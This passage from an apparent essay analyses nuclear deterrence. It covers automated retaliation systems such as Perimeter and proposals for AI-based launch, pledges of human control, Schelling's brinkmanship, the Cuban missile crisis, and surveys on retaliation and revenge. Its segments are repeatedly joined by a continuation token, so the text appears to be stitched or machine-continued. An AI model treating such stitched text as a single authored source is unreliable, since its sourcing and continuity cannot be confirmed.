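The experiments also found a backlash, though automation does not seem to have caused much of it. In the first experiment, both explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more threatening than the vague warning did. They also increased support for a significant rise in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. These effects were not significantly larger for the automated threat than for the human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz think that any nuclear threat provoked such strong feelings that automation could add little. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

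These threats also differed from Perimeter's. Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, and its system would respond to conventional forces before any nuclear explosion. The participants had also learned from the scenario that the system was real and switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a government would find this hard to prove, because it would not want to show an enemy its source code and could gain by claiming to have a system that did not exist. So even if a government automates its threat to show that it is not bluffing, an enemy may suspect that the system does not exist.

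Even a weak claim to have such a machine might deter an attacker. Suppose the attacker sees a 5 percent chance that human leaders would retaliate and believes that a working machine would make retaliation certain. In the two-move game, it would be deterred if it thought there was slightly more than a 4 percent chance that the machine exists.

### An American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones would leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy might then risk an attack, expecting to destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation.

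Few specialists agreed. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who saw benefits in using AI for early warning, replied in 2021 that accountable humans must still make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz list several technical dangers. A system would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train on. It might also act too fast for anyone to correct an error, and an officer in Petrov's position who was used to trusting the computer might not question it.

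A computer can also mislead people who keep full control. In the early 1980s the Soviets used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and the program contributed to their alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983.

Hacking is a further danger. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automated system that can be hacked could therefore make the kind of strike it was meant to deter more likely.

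The best reply to Lowther and McGiffin seems to be that there are safer ways to make sure an order gets through. Better-protected forces and communications can help without taking the decision away from people, and Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces for this reason. Delegation is another way, as with Johnson's instructions to senior commanders or Britain's sealed letters, though it has its own dangers. The case for automation is stronger for a country that fears losing its leaders and most of its weapons in one blow. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

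### Promises of human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites as examples Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

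In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between the United States and China as informal. They proposed a legally binding agreement among more of the nuclear powers, which the signatories would also write into their domestic law. They admitted that checking compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, but thought a formal promise would make the consequences of cheating more serious.

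The wording of such promises matters because a government can keep a human in the loop and still automate a great deal. Perimeter would probably satisfy a rule that only a person may order a launch, since an officer in the bunker had to give the order. A stricter rule might specify who that person must be and what they must be able to find out before deciding.

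## The Cuban missile crisis and threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a threat that falls between a doomsday machine, which makes retaliation certain, and an ordinary threat, which leaves a leader free to hold back. A state that would never choose mutual destruction can still take steps that make it more likely, and keep taking them until its opponent gives way. The opponent only has to believe that the two sides might fail to prevent a nuclear war, not that anyone would start one on purpose.

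Schelling pictured brinkmanship as two climbers roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is. A climber who moves down the slope endangers them both, although he has no wish to fall. If the brink were the sharp edge of a cliff, either could stand there safely, and neither would believe the other's threat to jump. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control.

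A government that says it will choose whether to retaliate has admitted that it is not committed, and the opponent may guess that it would rather hold back. Schelling would therefore not have been satisfied with the kind of doubt that Britain's sealed letters create. A government has to do something dangerous. It can't simply announce that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him until he starts rocking the boat.

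The man in the boat is trying to make someone act, which Schelling called compellence to distinguish it from deterrence. A defender trying to deter an advance can often wait for the enemy to move, but compelling a withdrawal usually means starting the punishment and continuing it until the enemy complies. Making destruction certain would be pointless, but creating a small risk of it might work. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance each time of setting off total war. Nobody can stop it until the enemy gives in. The daily chance has to be small, because war might otherwise begin before the enemy has had time to comply.

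### The highest risk each side would run

Suppose the attacker in the two-move game has taken some lesser prize, and the defender demands that it withdraw. The attacker gains 10 if it keeps the prize, gets 0 if it withdraws and loses 100 in a nuclear war. The defender loses 20 if it gives way, 160 in a war in which it retaliates, and nothing if the attacker withdraws. If *r* is the chance of war, the attacker will run the risk to get its way only if

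10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* > 0, so that *r* < 1/11,

and the defender only if

160*r* < 20, so that *r* < 1/8.

These limits, about 9 percent for the attacker and 12.5 percent for the defender, are the two sides' critical risks, meaning the highest chance of disaster each would accept rather than give way. Only the defender will bear a 10 percent risk, because it expects to lose 16 by standing firm and 20 by giving way, while the attacker expects to lose 1 by standing firm and nothing by withdrawing. A defender that can create a 10 percent risk should therefore win.

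The defender wins here because it would lose so much by giving way. If that loss were below about 14.5, the attacker would have the higher critical risk. The defender's concern for foreign civilians weakens its position. Without the 60 units assigned to their deaths, it would accept a risk of up to one in five.

Retaliation itself can also be left to chance. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour mention that a player whose opponent has struck first can threaten to move, with a probability above a certain threshold, to the outcome that is worst for both. Making the threat brings a temporary loss, but the opponent's rational response is to return to mutual restraint. In the two-move game, the threshold for deterring the attack is 1/11, so a 10 percent chance of retaliation would be enough. If the attack came anyway, the defender's expected loss would be 106, compared with 160 if it were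 certain to retaliate.

This makes a failed threat much less damaging, but a leader who rolls a ten-sided die and gets the number for retaliation has no more reason to retaliate than before. Brams and Kilgour would presumably want some precommitment to enforce the result, as they did in their criticism of Gauthier. Schelling's version does not need one as long as the chance really is outside the leader's control.

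### Several rounds and hidden resolve

The comparison of 1/8 with 1/11 assumes that each side knows the other's limit and that they face a single risk. In a real crisis, both sides must decide repeatedly while guessing how much risk the other will accept. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled a crisis as a sequence of moves under incomplete information, to give the ideas of resolve and critical risk a firmer basis. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, made both sides unsure of each other's resolve and found that the more resolved state may lose, and that greater resolve can make a state less likely to win.

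The more resolved side can lose if it overestimates how long its opponent will hold out. Suppose that each round carries a 7 percent risk of war, and that the attacker will accept a total risk of up to 9 percent and the defender up to 12.5 percent. The attacker expects the defender to give way after one round, so it is willing to go on. The defender wrongly thinks that it would need two rounds to outlast the attacker. Two rounds carry a total risk of about 13.5 percent, which is above the defender's limit, so it gives way at once.

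In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the Cuban crisis this way, with one step for each of its thirteen days. Each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself but not for its opponent. The risk of catastrophe rises every day until one side gives in. A side that fears catastrophe more gives in sooner, so a side whose opponent is still holding out late in the crisis has reason to think that the opponent fears it less.

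The last day, when war is certain unless someone gives way, is the easiest to work through. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −20, and catastrophe is worth anything from −100 to 0 to each side, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a side gives way if catastrophe would be worse for it than about −37. Each side therefore stands firm with probability 0.37, and the chance that both do is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 percent. Catastrophe can happen even if both sides are rational and regard it as worse than losing, because each has reason to hope that the other will give way. Using numbers consistent with the participants' own estimates, Dixit and colleagues found the risks in 1962 "frighteningly high".

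### The risks of October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy saw photographs showing that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had hoped to keep the sites secret until they were ready. Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion, but by 20 October most favoured starting with a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

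A blockade could stop new missiles from arriving but could not remove the ones already in Cuba. Dixit and colleagues interpret it as brinkmanship, in that it created a risk of war that Khrushchev could end by withdrawing. An air strike would have destroyed some of those missiles, but it might have killed Soviet troops and led to a missile launch. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) later added this kind of trade-off between military power and risk to his model. He found that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

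Kennedy also created risk deliberately on 27 October, when he sent Khrushchev a private letter demanding an answer within 12 to 24 hours. Otherwise, both leaders mostly tried to limit the danger. American ships let a tanker through without boarding it and made only a cursory search of a freighter. The Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, told the ships carrying its longer-range missiles to stop or turn round. It also ordered its commander in Cuba to resist any attack with everything except nuclear weapons. Several of the most dangerous events happened without orders from either leader.

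| Event | Who or what caused it | Did the leaders know of it during the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Cuba | Kennedy's order | Yes |
| American bombers fly past their turnaround points towards Soviet airspace | General Curtis LeMay, reportedly without Kennedy's authority | Kennedy did not know of the order |
| American U-2 spy plane enters Soviet airspace | The pilot strayed | Yes |
| Soviet missile shoots down a U-2 over Cuba | A local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended | Yes |
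| Submarine captain calls for a nuclear torpedo | He thought that he was under attack | No |

The submarine was B-59, one of four that had left their base in northern Russia on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The submarines suffered extreme heat and equipment failures, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface among American ships and aircraft to charge its batteries. Aircraft flew low over the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired their cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought that war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo.

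In the best-known account, from the radio officer Vadim Orlov, three officers had to agree before firing, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. A later account, described by the National Security Archive, makes the escape look more like luck. In it, a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

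Neither account is certain. In his only known public statement, in 1997, Arkhipov described the incident as something that could have happened, left out his own role, and used the word "nuclear" only when discussing a newspaper headline. The men who later confirmed Savitsky's order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower.

The Americans did not know that the submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the navy's procedure for signalling to submarines with practice depth charges, so they had accepted some danger of a clash, but not of a clash with nuclear-armed submarines. The danger continued after the settlement. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the navy forced another submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface on 31 October, again without knowing what it carried.

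An invasion would also have been riskier than American leaders realised. By 26 October they knew that Cuba held short-range rockets capable of carrying nuclear warheads. But according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, "Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba"* (2022), American intelligence never detected the Soviet warheads that were on the island from 4 October to 1 December.

### Whether fear of losing control moved the leaders

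The B-59 incident cannot have influenced either leader, because neither knew about it. A hidden risk makes war more likely without pressuring the opponent, much as the Soviet Perimeter system could not deter anyone who had never heard of it. The two U-2 incidents are more likely to have influenced the leaders, but they came late in the crisis. The Presidium had decided before Kennedy's speech on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it also meant to look for a better deal.

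Khrushchev's changing demands fit Schelling's theory quite well, because he asked for more when the risk seemed lower. On 26 October he privately offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. A day later he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think he was encouraged by the mild enforcement of the blockade and by an American newspaper column suggesting such a swap.

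On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. He seems to have decided this before receiving Kennedy's private letter, which contained both the deadline and a secret offer to remove the American missiles from Turkey later, so neither is likely to be the main reason. By then, a Soviet missile had shot down one American aircraft and another aircraft had strayed over the Soviet Union. The timing suggests that fear of losing control mattered, but Khrushchev could equally have feared a deliberate American attack. Kennedy's advisers were planning an air strike for 29 or 30 October. The two fears require different theories, because only the first depends on chance.

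After the shootdown, fear made most of Kennedy's advisers more willing to attack, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said, "We haven't got but one more day". Fear also led Kennedy to make a concession on the missiles in Turkey, which were obsolete but which he could have insisted on keeping.

Kennedy thought there was a 20 percent chance of war on the day the blockade began, and he reportedly later put it between one in three and even. If he had in mind a war that would do 160 units of harm, the risk made sense only if giving way would do at least 32 units of harm at the first estimate, and 53 to 80 at the later ones. That is a lot of harm to expect from accepting missiles that McNamara thought had not changed the military balance at all, even if Kennedy had good political reasons to resist them. Kennedy may have been thinking of a smaller war, or he may not have been comparing harms in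 this way. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because American nuclear superiority seemed to leave Khrushchev no choice but to back down. He later concluded that the higher estimates had been right, since the leaders were losing control.

These gaps are a reason to be cautious about any neat model of the crisis. A writer in the Cold War International History Project's CWIHP Bulletin (2024) complains that without rigorous evidence "political science models rushed in where angels feared to tread". A contributor to a roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of unintended war.

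### Who controls the chance

Powell doubted that the possibility of an accident could make a nuclear threat credible, as Schelling's argument required. If leaders are rational and control their forces, he argued, they will keep a limited war limited, and "there is nothing to be left to chance". An accident does not itself launch a country's missiles, and its leaders must still decide whether to respond, as Kennedy did after the U-2 was lost over Cuba.

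In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders keep this choice but think that the choice is a source of risk. A frightened, angry or humiliated leader may do something that he would reject when calm, and his opponent knows it. They identify three sources of risk: leaders may overreact to accidents, lose control of themselves, or fail to control other people and then misread what those people have done.

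On this view, the danger depends on both the chance of a serious incident and the chance that a leader would respond with escalation that ends in nuclear war. If the first is 50 percent and the second is 20 percent, the total risk is 10 percent, enough to sway the attacker in the example. If the attacker knew that the leader would never escalate, the risk from that source would fall to zero, however many aircraft were lost, and the leader would have to rely on the risk that someone else would escalate by mistake.

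Savitsky seems to have believed that he was already at war, so firing would not have looked pointless to him. The chance in Schelling's threat often comes from people like him acting on a mistaken belief or out of fear. If his torpedo had destroyed an American ship, Kennedy's threat would have failed, and he would have had to decide whether to retaliate for an attack that no Soviet leader had ordered.

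### Risking a massacre without intending one

Brinkmanship seems to avoid the objection that it is wrong to intend a massacre. A man who rocks a boat does not intend to drown his companion, even conditionally, and he hopes the boat will stay upright. Kavka likewise distinguished risking an accidental death from risking becoming a deliberate killer.

But unlike the risk of capsizing a boat, the risk of slipping into nuclear war is frightening only because officers on both sides are ready to fire when ordered. Grisez and Kenny would condemn that readiness whether or not the leader shares it. Grisez's objection about means also applies in part, because the brinkman chooses the danger of deaths as a means of pressuring the enemy, even though he doesn't choose the deaths themselves.

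McMahan's principle, that it is wrong to risk doing wrong unless something outweighs the risk, applies more directly. Brinkmanship compares badly on this principle with an ordinary deterrent, which in the earlier example exposed foreign civilians to an expected loss of 0.6 units. A defender who runs a 10 percent risk to get its way exposes them to an expected loss of 6, ten times as much, in a dispute over something it values at 20. Brinkmanship also deliberately makes war more likely for a time, whereas deterrence is at least meant to make it less likely.

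The best defence of Kennedy is that giving way might have been more dangerous. Khrushchev planned to finish installing the missiles by mid-November and then issue an ultimatum over West Berlin. If the ultimatum would have brought a 15 percent chance of nuclear war, accepting a 10 percent chance in October could have saved lives on balance. Nobody could have known these figures, but a leader who takes such a risk needs some reason to think the alternative is worse.

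### Whether nuclear threats coerce

Political scientists disagree about how much nuclear threats can achieve beyond deterring an attack on the threatener's own territory. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe the dispute, Matthew Kroenig thinks that nuclear weapons can coerce effectively and that having a larger arsenal than the opponent helps. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann call them "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, and they argue that threats to use them offensively are not believable. A nuclear-armed victim could retaliate, and attacking even a state without nuclear weapons would have severe political and economic consequences. Compellence is also hard because everyone can see that the target has given in.

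Each side can find support in the Cuban crisis. The United States had a vast nuclear advantage and the Soviet Union removed its missiles, as Kroenig would expect. But Kennedy wanted to undo a recent Soviet move near his own coast, which is very different from using nuclear blackmail for gain, and he promised not to invade Cuba and to remove the missiles from Turkey. One crisis is not enough to separate the effects of American superiority, the blockade, the danger of accidents and the concessions. Comparisons of many crises have a related problem, because governments do not choose at random when to make threats.

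Experiments avoid that problem, and Schwartz and Horowitz think theirs support the believers. Their British participants found an explicit nuclear threat more credible than a vague warning and were more willing to give in to it. But these experiments test only part of Schelling's theory, because the participants read about a threat and did not experience a growing danger. Schelling would not have expected a threat to achieve much before the person making it had begun to raise the risk to both sides.

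## Reputation and revenge as reasons to strike back

In the two-move game, retaliating after an attack only adds 60 units to the defender's losses. But the game leaves out some possible reasons to retaliate. Retaliation might discourage other attackers, which matters if the defender still has something to lose. The people who launched the attack might also deserve it. Even a leader with no good reason to retaliate might badly want revenge.

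### Retaliating to impress the next attacker

Suppose the defender expects five more crises, and retaliating now would lower the chance of an attack in each from 20 to 5 percent. If an attack does the defender 100 units of harm, retaliation prevents an expected 0.15 × 100 × 5 = 75 units, more than the 60 units of harm it brings on the defender. With four later crises, the two amounts would be equal. If the first attack has left no country to protect, retaliation prevents no later harm.

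The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that even the favourable case is harder to defend than it looks. He imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, where a local rival in each town in turn decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not influence the rival in the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The argument rules out fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest, even though that seems sensible. Likewise, a defender facing exactly five more crises would have no reason to retaliate in the fifth, and therefore none in the fourth or any earlier one, so the saving of 75 units would disappear. Selten found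 no mistake in this argument but said that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the common-sense answer can hold if the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of firm they face. The same reasoning applies to the nuclear game. Suppose there will be two crises with different attackers, who both initially see a 5 percent chance that the defender is vengeful and always retaliates. That is below the threshold of 1/11, so it would not deter an attack if there were only one crisis. But with a second crisis to come, a defender who is not vengeful has a reason to retaliate in the first, because holding back would reveal its type and invite the second attack.

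A defender who is not vengeful cannot retaliate every time, because the second attacker would then learn nothing from retaliation. In equilibrium, the total chance of retaliation in the first crisis is 55 percent. An attacker who saw retaliation would put the chance that the defender was vengeful at 5/55, or exactly 1/11. A 5 percent chance that the defender is vengeful is therefore enough to deter the first of two attacks, even though it would not deter a single attack.

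This reasoning suits limited attacks. A country that has lost one base still has nearly everything to protect, and a limited reply does less harm. If the reply causes 6 units of harm and lowers the chance of a full-scale attack in a single later crisis from 20 to 5 percent, it prevents 15 units of expected harm, though the enemy might respond by escalating. An all-out attack is more like the case of the last town. Seeing it go unpunished might encourage some other governments to launch nuclear attacks. A defender who cares about foreigners should count that danger, but retaliation would have to prevent 60 units of harm elsewhere to be worth it, and the surviving countries might find a less deadly way to punish the attacker.

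Scholars also disagree about how much states gain from a reputation for carrying out threats. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders tend to attribute an opponent's firmness to its character but its retreats to its circumstances. If so, a state that holds back once will rarely look weak to its enemies. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders judged threats by the opponent's power at the time and the interests at stake. Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found instead that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

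These findings may be compatible, since a government could consider an opponent's record when choosing whom to challenge and then focus on the military balance once a crisis began. But none of them concerns nuclear retaliation, which no country has ever carried out. The drop from 20 to 5 percent is therefore a guess, and a leader would be relying on it to justify killing a great many people.

### Self-defence after the attack

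Daniel Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, gives a moral argument for punishing attackers to discourage others. He starts from a principle of self-defence: if a man's wrongdoing forces a woman to choose between harming him and being harmed herself, she may harm him, roughly in proportion to the danger. This lets her fight off an attack, and Farrell thinks it can also let her punish the attacker afterwards. If there are no police, and onlookers are more likely to attack her if they see her do nothing, the first attacker is responsible for that danger too. She may then harm him enough to restore the security she had before.

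A prior threat allows a victim to punish her attacker more than self-defence alone would justify. In Farrell's example, self-defence alone would justify six months' imprisonment, but the victim has threatened two years, which is about what it would take to prevent another attack. The attacker might object that she put her own credibility at stake by making the threat. Farrell replies that if decent people could make threats but never enforce them, nobody would believe their threats after the first one failed. He therefore treats making threats, and enforcing them when necessary, as a single strategy of self-protection.

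Carrying out a threat is not always necessary. Farrell imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom threatens to kill the other if attacked. The other attacks anyway, fails, and then changes so completely that he will never be a danger to anyone again. Farrell thinks it would be wrong to kill him now, unless we say he deserves it. A country destroyed by an attack is in a similar position, even if its attacker is unrepentant, because retaliation can no longer protect it.

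Finkelstein, who rejected the argument from automatic devices to punishment by hand, has a test that could permit retaliation even here. She treats an increased chance of deterring someone as a benefit in itself, much as a lottery ticket can be a gift even if it doesn't win. On her view, carrying out a failed threat is rational if the benefit of having made it outweighed the full loss from carrying it out. She does not discount that loss by the chance that the threat will work, because the person deciding already knows that it hasn't.

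In Finkelstein's example, Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job and threatens to tell his wife about his affair. Deterring him is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat lowers the chance that he will apply from 80 to 60 percent, so its expected benefit is $200. Telling his wife would cost Abigail $300, because she is the one he is having the affair with. The threat looks worthwhile in advance, because there is only a 60 percent chance that she will have to carry it out, for an expected cost of $180. But the $200 benefit is less than the $300 cost of carrying out the threat, so by Finkelstein's test she should neither make it nor carry it out.

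In the nuclear game, an intention that lowers the chance of attack from 10 to 1 percent is worth 0.09 × 100 = 9 units, far less than the 60 units lost by retaliating. Finkelstein herself expects nuclear threats to fail the test. A threat would pass only if it lowered the chance of attack by more than 60 percentage points, say from 70 to 5 percent. By this test, retaliation would then be rational even though it helped nobody. This seems wrong for the same reason that Gauthier's original argument did, since the threat's earlier chance of success is worth nothing once it has failed, just as a lottery ticket is worth nothing after it has lost. As with Gauthier's policies, the result also depends on how many years of deterrence count. At 9 units a year, retaliation would first become rational in the seventh year, when the total benefit reaches 63 units.

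### The people in the city

Finkelstein suggests a similar moral comparison, weighing the benefit of the threat against the wrong of carrying it out. But she and Farrell mainly have in mind harm to the wrongdoer. Farrell limits his principle to penalties "directed only at offenders for offenses". He leaves open whether harming innocent people to deter someone else could ever be right, but says his principles do not justify it.

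Finkelstein likewise rejects shooting a fleeing suspect merely as a lesson to other suspects, because violence against each person needs its own justification. Destroying a city to deter future attackers would use all its residents as such a lesson. She tentatively defends the police rule because everyone in a society might gain from it, and she notes that a suspect can avoid harm by stopping. The residents of an enemy city have not agreed to such a rule and, as Dworkin pointed out, cannot call off the attack.

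Retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it, could give a reason to retaliate even after total destruction. But it applies only to wrongdoers, who, as Lewis observed, would be a small share of the victims. If 500 officials in a city of five million had a part in the attack, 9,999 of every 10,000 victims would have had none. Retribution might support a strike on an isolated command bunker, but it counts heavily against destroying the city.

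### The psychology of revenge

People often want revenge without making these distinctions. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, argue that this desire makes a second strike credible. In their account, the instinct evolved because it deterred attackers, but avengers don't need to think about deterrence. They strike back because they expect it to feel good, just as babies prefer sugar water without knowing anything about calories.

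They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a measured, tit-for-tat response that comes from anger. Negative reciprocity aims to change the opponent's behaviour and leaves room for reconciliation. Revenge comes from hatred, aims to make the enemy suffer, and is usually out of proportion to the original harm. They expect limited wars to produce negative reciprocity and a devastating first strike to produce revenge. If they are right, the wish to retaliate is strongest after a devastating first strike, when reputation gives no reason to do so.

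The article reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of that research supports the distinction. In a study of the Arab-Israeli conflict, making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it. Brain studies have found that thinking about retaliation activates reward centres, although in some experiments most people felt worse after retaliating.

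These findings fall far short of showing that nuclear retaliation is "emotionally inevitable", a claim that is hard to reconcile with Denis Healey's decision not to retaliate. The article also describes automatic systems such as the Soviet Dead Hand, or Perimeter, as psychologically unnecessary. But Perimeter was meant to get an order through after the leaders were dead, and hatred would not have made that possible.

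McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi help explain why someone might want revenge on a city. People seeking revenge often hold a whole group responsible for what one member did, especially if the group looks united. The wish for revenge is therefore a poor guide to who deserves punishment.

### Bombing an Iranian city

Blame of this kind appears in the best-known survey experiment on nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 about an imaginary war, modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship in response to sanctions, and Congress had declared war. The United States could march on Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

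Sagan and Valentino give the main results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later reply to critics. 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred a conventional attack that would kill the same number. Parker (2017) reports in *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* that about 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million.

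Parker also reports that belief in retribution was strongly related to support for the nuclear strike. A large majority of those who favoured the strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for the attack on the ship because they had not overthrown their government. It is hard to tell whether these respondents wanted to punish Iranians or blamed them to justify a strike that would save American soldiers.

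The results depend on the choices people are offered. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, describes a version that added a diplomatic deal, which 41.1 percent accepted, while 40.3 percent still chose the nuclear strike. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment with different questions. According to the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily, support in their study fell dramatically when the format changed even slightly, especially when respondents had to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians nope* (2019), a blog post about the replication, attributes the belief that Americans are comfortable with such attacks to a carelessly worded title, and warns that this belief could weaken restraint.

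A larger experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), varied the number of American lives at stake. In autumn 2024 the researchers recruited 2,957 Americans online, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose between continuing a ground war that the United States expected to win and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Depending on the version, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans, or the scenario gave no figure.

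Support for the strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save, but was already considerable at 100. When the strike would save 8,000 soldiers, support was higher if it reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero than if it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers also asked about eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and agreement that "some people deserve to suffer", and each predicted support for the strike. Several of the others, including views on gun ownership and closing the border, may reflect party loyalty as much as a wish to punish. Among Republicans, 67.6 percent scored high on the scale of punitive attitudes, compared with 7.7 percent of Democrats.

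The researchers warn that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands may accept it as a lesser evil when the alternative would kill millions. A president choosing from a war plan might be swayed in the same way, since the largest option can make the others look restrained.

In all of these scenarios, the United States would be using nuclear weapons first, against a country that had none, and the strike would save American soldiers. None of them involves a failed nuclear threat. The experiments show that many people will accept civilian deaths for a benefit to their own side, but not that people would kill civilians for no benefit.

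### Asking directly about nuclear retaliation

Surveys have often found low support for retaliating after a nuclear attack. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. They chose this scenario because they expected people to be especially likely to want nuclear retaliation, yet support for it was low in all three countries. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) reports a poll that found strong reluctance to retaliate for a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine.

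Both scenarios concern attacks on allies, which may provoke a weaker wish for revenge than attacks on one's own country. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi suggest that this is partly why governments station small numbers of troops in allied countries, since governments would want to fight if their own soldiers were killed.

UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports a survey of 750 veterans and serving members of the armed forces, taken from 9 to 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. Of the respondents, 21 percent said nuclear weapons should never be used, and 47 percent would allow their use only in limited and extreme circumstances. Among respondents who wanted limits, 62 percent supported allowing use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 33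 percent only against strictly military targets.

The survey also asked whether respondents would obey an order to help bomb a civilian city with nuclear weapons. Forty-four percent said they would comply and 42 percent said they would refuse. The other 14 percent gave other answers, some saying it would depend on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first. If a launch needed three people, each deciding independently and as likely to comply as these respondents, the chance that all three would obey would be about 8.5 percent, just too low to deter the attacker in the game. Real missile crews are probably much more likely to obey, because the services select and train them for the job.

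### From a survey answer to a leader's decision

Surveys about nuclear retaliation may understate support for it because respondents have not just lost a city. Sagan and Valentino thought their own experiment might understate support for nuclear use for a similar reason, since it could not reproduce the urgency and emotion of 1945. But wartime feeling does not always change opinions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment with a representative sample of Russians, whose views on using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had started that war, however, and had not suffered a nuclear attack.

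Leaders may also differ from the average citizen. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi think leaders are more sensitive to outside threats and so more inclined to seek revenge. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's study reacted to automated threats differently from the public, which is another reason not to use public surveys to predict what officials would do. Public opinion could influence a president after a limited attack, but an all-out one might leave nobody to consult.

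Even low support for retaliation, though, is not very reassuring to an attacker. If 80 percent of possible leaders would hold back, the 20 percent chance of retaliation would still be more than twice the threshold. An attacker could safely rely on a survey only if it showed near-unanimous restraint and the attacker believed that respondents would still hold back after a nuclear attack.

### Deterrence without a doctrine

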